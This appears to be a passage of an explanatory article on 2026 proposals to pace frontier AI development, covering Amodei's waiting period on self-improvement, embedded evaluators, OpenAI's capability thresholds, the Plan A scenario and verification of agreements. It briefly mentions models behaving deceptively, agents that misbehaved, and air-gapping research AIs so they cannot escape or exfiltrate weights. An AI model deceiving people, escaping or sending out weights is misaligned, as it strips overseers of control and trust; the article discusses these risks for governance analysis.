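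Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. Today's models can behave deceptively and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have more to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spend it on alignment. His argument meets the condition in Gan's model, where delay helps only if safety knowledge grows with time.

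OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call too, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, companies would still use AI internally to build better AI.

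The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. It had grounds for suspicion, because China would be agreeing to slow down while its rival worked to keep it behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking, and he backs restrictions on its access to advanced chips.

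### What has started

By 15 October, six employees of the outside evaluator METR were working with Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

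Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original promise excellent but thinks the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. The companies also choose who evaluates them.

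The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that its terms concern internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such arrangements could help verify a slowdown, but they don't require one.

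In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to improve safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI now cites that competitive disadvantage as a reason for common rules.

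Its pause came after its agents had misbehaved. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of how a developer weighs waiting when nothing has gone wrong, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company that expects a lead to compound should resist that kind of delay most.

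Anthropic is also using the time to improve safety and security. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. If safety and security aren't good enough by January, it will wait longer. Investors didn't seem to think the delay would set the company back. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price is weak evidence of how much a far longer pause would hurt the company.

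In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Ahead of their November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert system could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but nothing Bessent described would limit how fast either country automates its research.

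### A speed limit on the loop

Most of these measures concern safety in general. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes legislation that includes a limit on self-improvement itself. A company that had built a much more capable frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and people could study the model in the meantime. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which its staff may use the new model for safety and security work.

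A wait of this kind sets a minimum length for each cycle of improvement. If companies obeyed a law requiring such a wait, Ord's proof would rule out growth to infinity at a finite date, though growth could still be very fast.

The length of the wait matters a good deal. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 50% in each development cycle. The calculation below assumes that the wait adds its full length to a six-month cycle:

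| Waiting period | Length of a cycle | Maximum growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 11.4-fold |
| 14 days | About 6.5 months | 9.6-fold |
| 90 days | About 9 months | 5.1-fold |

The company would lose less time than the full wait because it could continue its research with older models. It might also avoid the rule by giving its researchers many small upgrades, none of which counted as a large advance. Regulators would have to decide when an upgraded model counts as a new one.

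Chan and colleagues suggest several other limits that governments could consider. A company might have to show that it can monitor its automated research before expanding it, or keep its models' capabilities from rising by more than a set amount in a given period. Officials could work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs during an emergency. Some AI systems that do research might have to run on networks with no outside connection, so that they couldn't escape or send out a model's weights. One reason for such precautions, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that AI systems doing research inside a company have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models.

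Giving officials the power to pause particular computing jobs would suit the software loop better than banning large training runs. It would also let hospitals and other customers keep using existing models. But officials would need to know what each job was for. Thousands of copies of a model might use the same amount of computing whether they were answering customers' questions or looking for a better training method.

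### A limit on capability

OpenAI's proposal, published hours after Amodei's, would limit how far AI can surpass people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and with other tests.

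If a pause stops every company at once, the leader stays ahead. A shared limit would instead let every company continue up to the same threshold, so followers can catch up while the leader waits, as in the earlier example with a ceiling on software. That might make a limit more attractive to followers than to the leader. But the leader could spend the wait buying hardware or developing methods to use as soon as it was allowed to continue.

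The proposal leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI will publish its own figures, but it calculates them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a shared standard, but he wants the law to enforce the limits, while OpenAI relies on agreement between companies.

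### Plan A

The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend the plan but don't predict that it will happen. It depends above all on a joint regulatory regime with China, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains. In the scenario, analysts keep warning the American government that China will continue its research if America slows down alone.

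In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, all AI research is made public, and dozens of companies around the world are allowed to catch up with the leaders. Publishing research would remove much of the advantage a company gets from keeping a better method secret. But it could also speed everyone up, as sharing does in Burtsev's model, so the overall pace would have to be limited too. A secret project could also use the published methods without revealing its own.

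To discourage secret projects, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence that threatens computing hardware. This deterrence would probably need some of the same conditions as MAIM, including hardware that rivals can find and destroy.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the politics to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside greed and personal interest. The comparison is fair as a forecast but weaker as a criticism, because the plan is meant to show governments what they could aim for. The US-China alert system is at least a small step in that direction.

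### Which checks could find algorithmic research

Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for its June proposal, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Inspectors can count missiles, but a check that catches a large training run may miss research on algorithms, which may consist of thousands of small experiments on machines that also do permitted work.

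| Check | Could it find a secret large training run? | Could it find secret algorithmic research? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Perhaps, if the run needs a large new site | Hardly ever |
| Records of who owns advanced chips | Not directly, but they limit where it could happen | Not directly, but they limit how fast it could go |
| Oversight of declared data centres | Yes, at those sites | Only if inspectors can tell what each job is for |
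| Embedded evaluators | Yes, at the companies they work in | Probably, from internal records and conversations with staff |
| Employees who report violations | Yes, if they know and dare to speak | Yes, but fewer people may know as AI does more of the work |
| Tests of released models | Only after release | Only as an improvement that is hard to explain |

Chan and colleagues cite two studies from July 2025 on tools for verifying an agreement: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker and colleagues and *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The first covers rules for large-scale AI development and deployment, which should be easier to check than a ban on small experiments.

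Embedded evaluators have the best chance of noticing that a company is still improving its algorithms, because they can compare its promises with its research records. But METR's staff at Anthropic can't look for a project at another company, let alone in another country. A government that wanted to cheat could also admit inspectors to its declared laboratories and do the forbidden work elsewhere.

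Controlling chips would slow a secret project even if nobody found it. If research speed is proportional to hardware, a secret site with a tenth of a developer's usual hardware would make about 18 days of normal progress in six months, and one with half the hardware would make three months' worth. So inspectors may be able to tolerate a few missing chips, as long as they can account for most of the total. Missing chips would matter more if the secret project found methods that needed much less computing power, which algorithmic research aims to find.

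A workable agreement would probably combine evaluators inside known laboratories with good records of where the chips are. Each government would also have to let foreigners, or an organisation that both sides trusted, see some of its most valuable secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls what Anthropic proposed "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and doubts that the race can slow down.

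### The case against slowing

A slowdown would delay the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people could die waiting for treatments that a year's delay had held back, and they would gain nothing from a safer takeoff later. Chan and colleagues also say that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades.

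The benefits lost in a slowdown would depend on what it stopped. Semafor argues that current models could support years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped today, once there are enough data centres to run them. A waiting period on self-improvement would still allow those uses. The losses from an indefinite halt would eventually be much larger, because some discoveries may need AI that doesn't yet exist.

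Developers outside an agreement could also gain on those inside it. If an American law made companies wait 90 days with each new generation of models, and each wait delayed them by the full 90 days, a six-month lead over China would disappear after two generations and a twelve-month lead after four. The same could happen between companies if the rules were voluntary. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was postponing its next training run.

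Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He would offset the danger of a slower pace by restricting China's access to chips at the same time. Zvi thinks the American lead allows more caution than Amodei believes it does. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The answer would show whether Amodei objects only because he fears losing to China or also because he thinks development should continue anyway. Better verification could make a global pause acceptable to someone with only the first objection, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks development should continue regardless.

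Governments could also abuse the power to stop research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except its favourite. If leads compound, even a brief order to slow down could do lasting harm to the other companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also fears that the leading companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow.

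Amodei's proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small firms but not a newcomer that was about to catch up. An independent agency, clear legal grounds for each order and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder. These safeguards would also take time, and a regulator facing a fast takeoff might have only weeks. It might have to stop a company before hearing its appeal, using evidence that neither the public nor the company's rivals could see.
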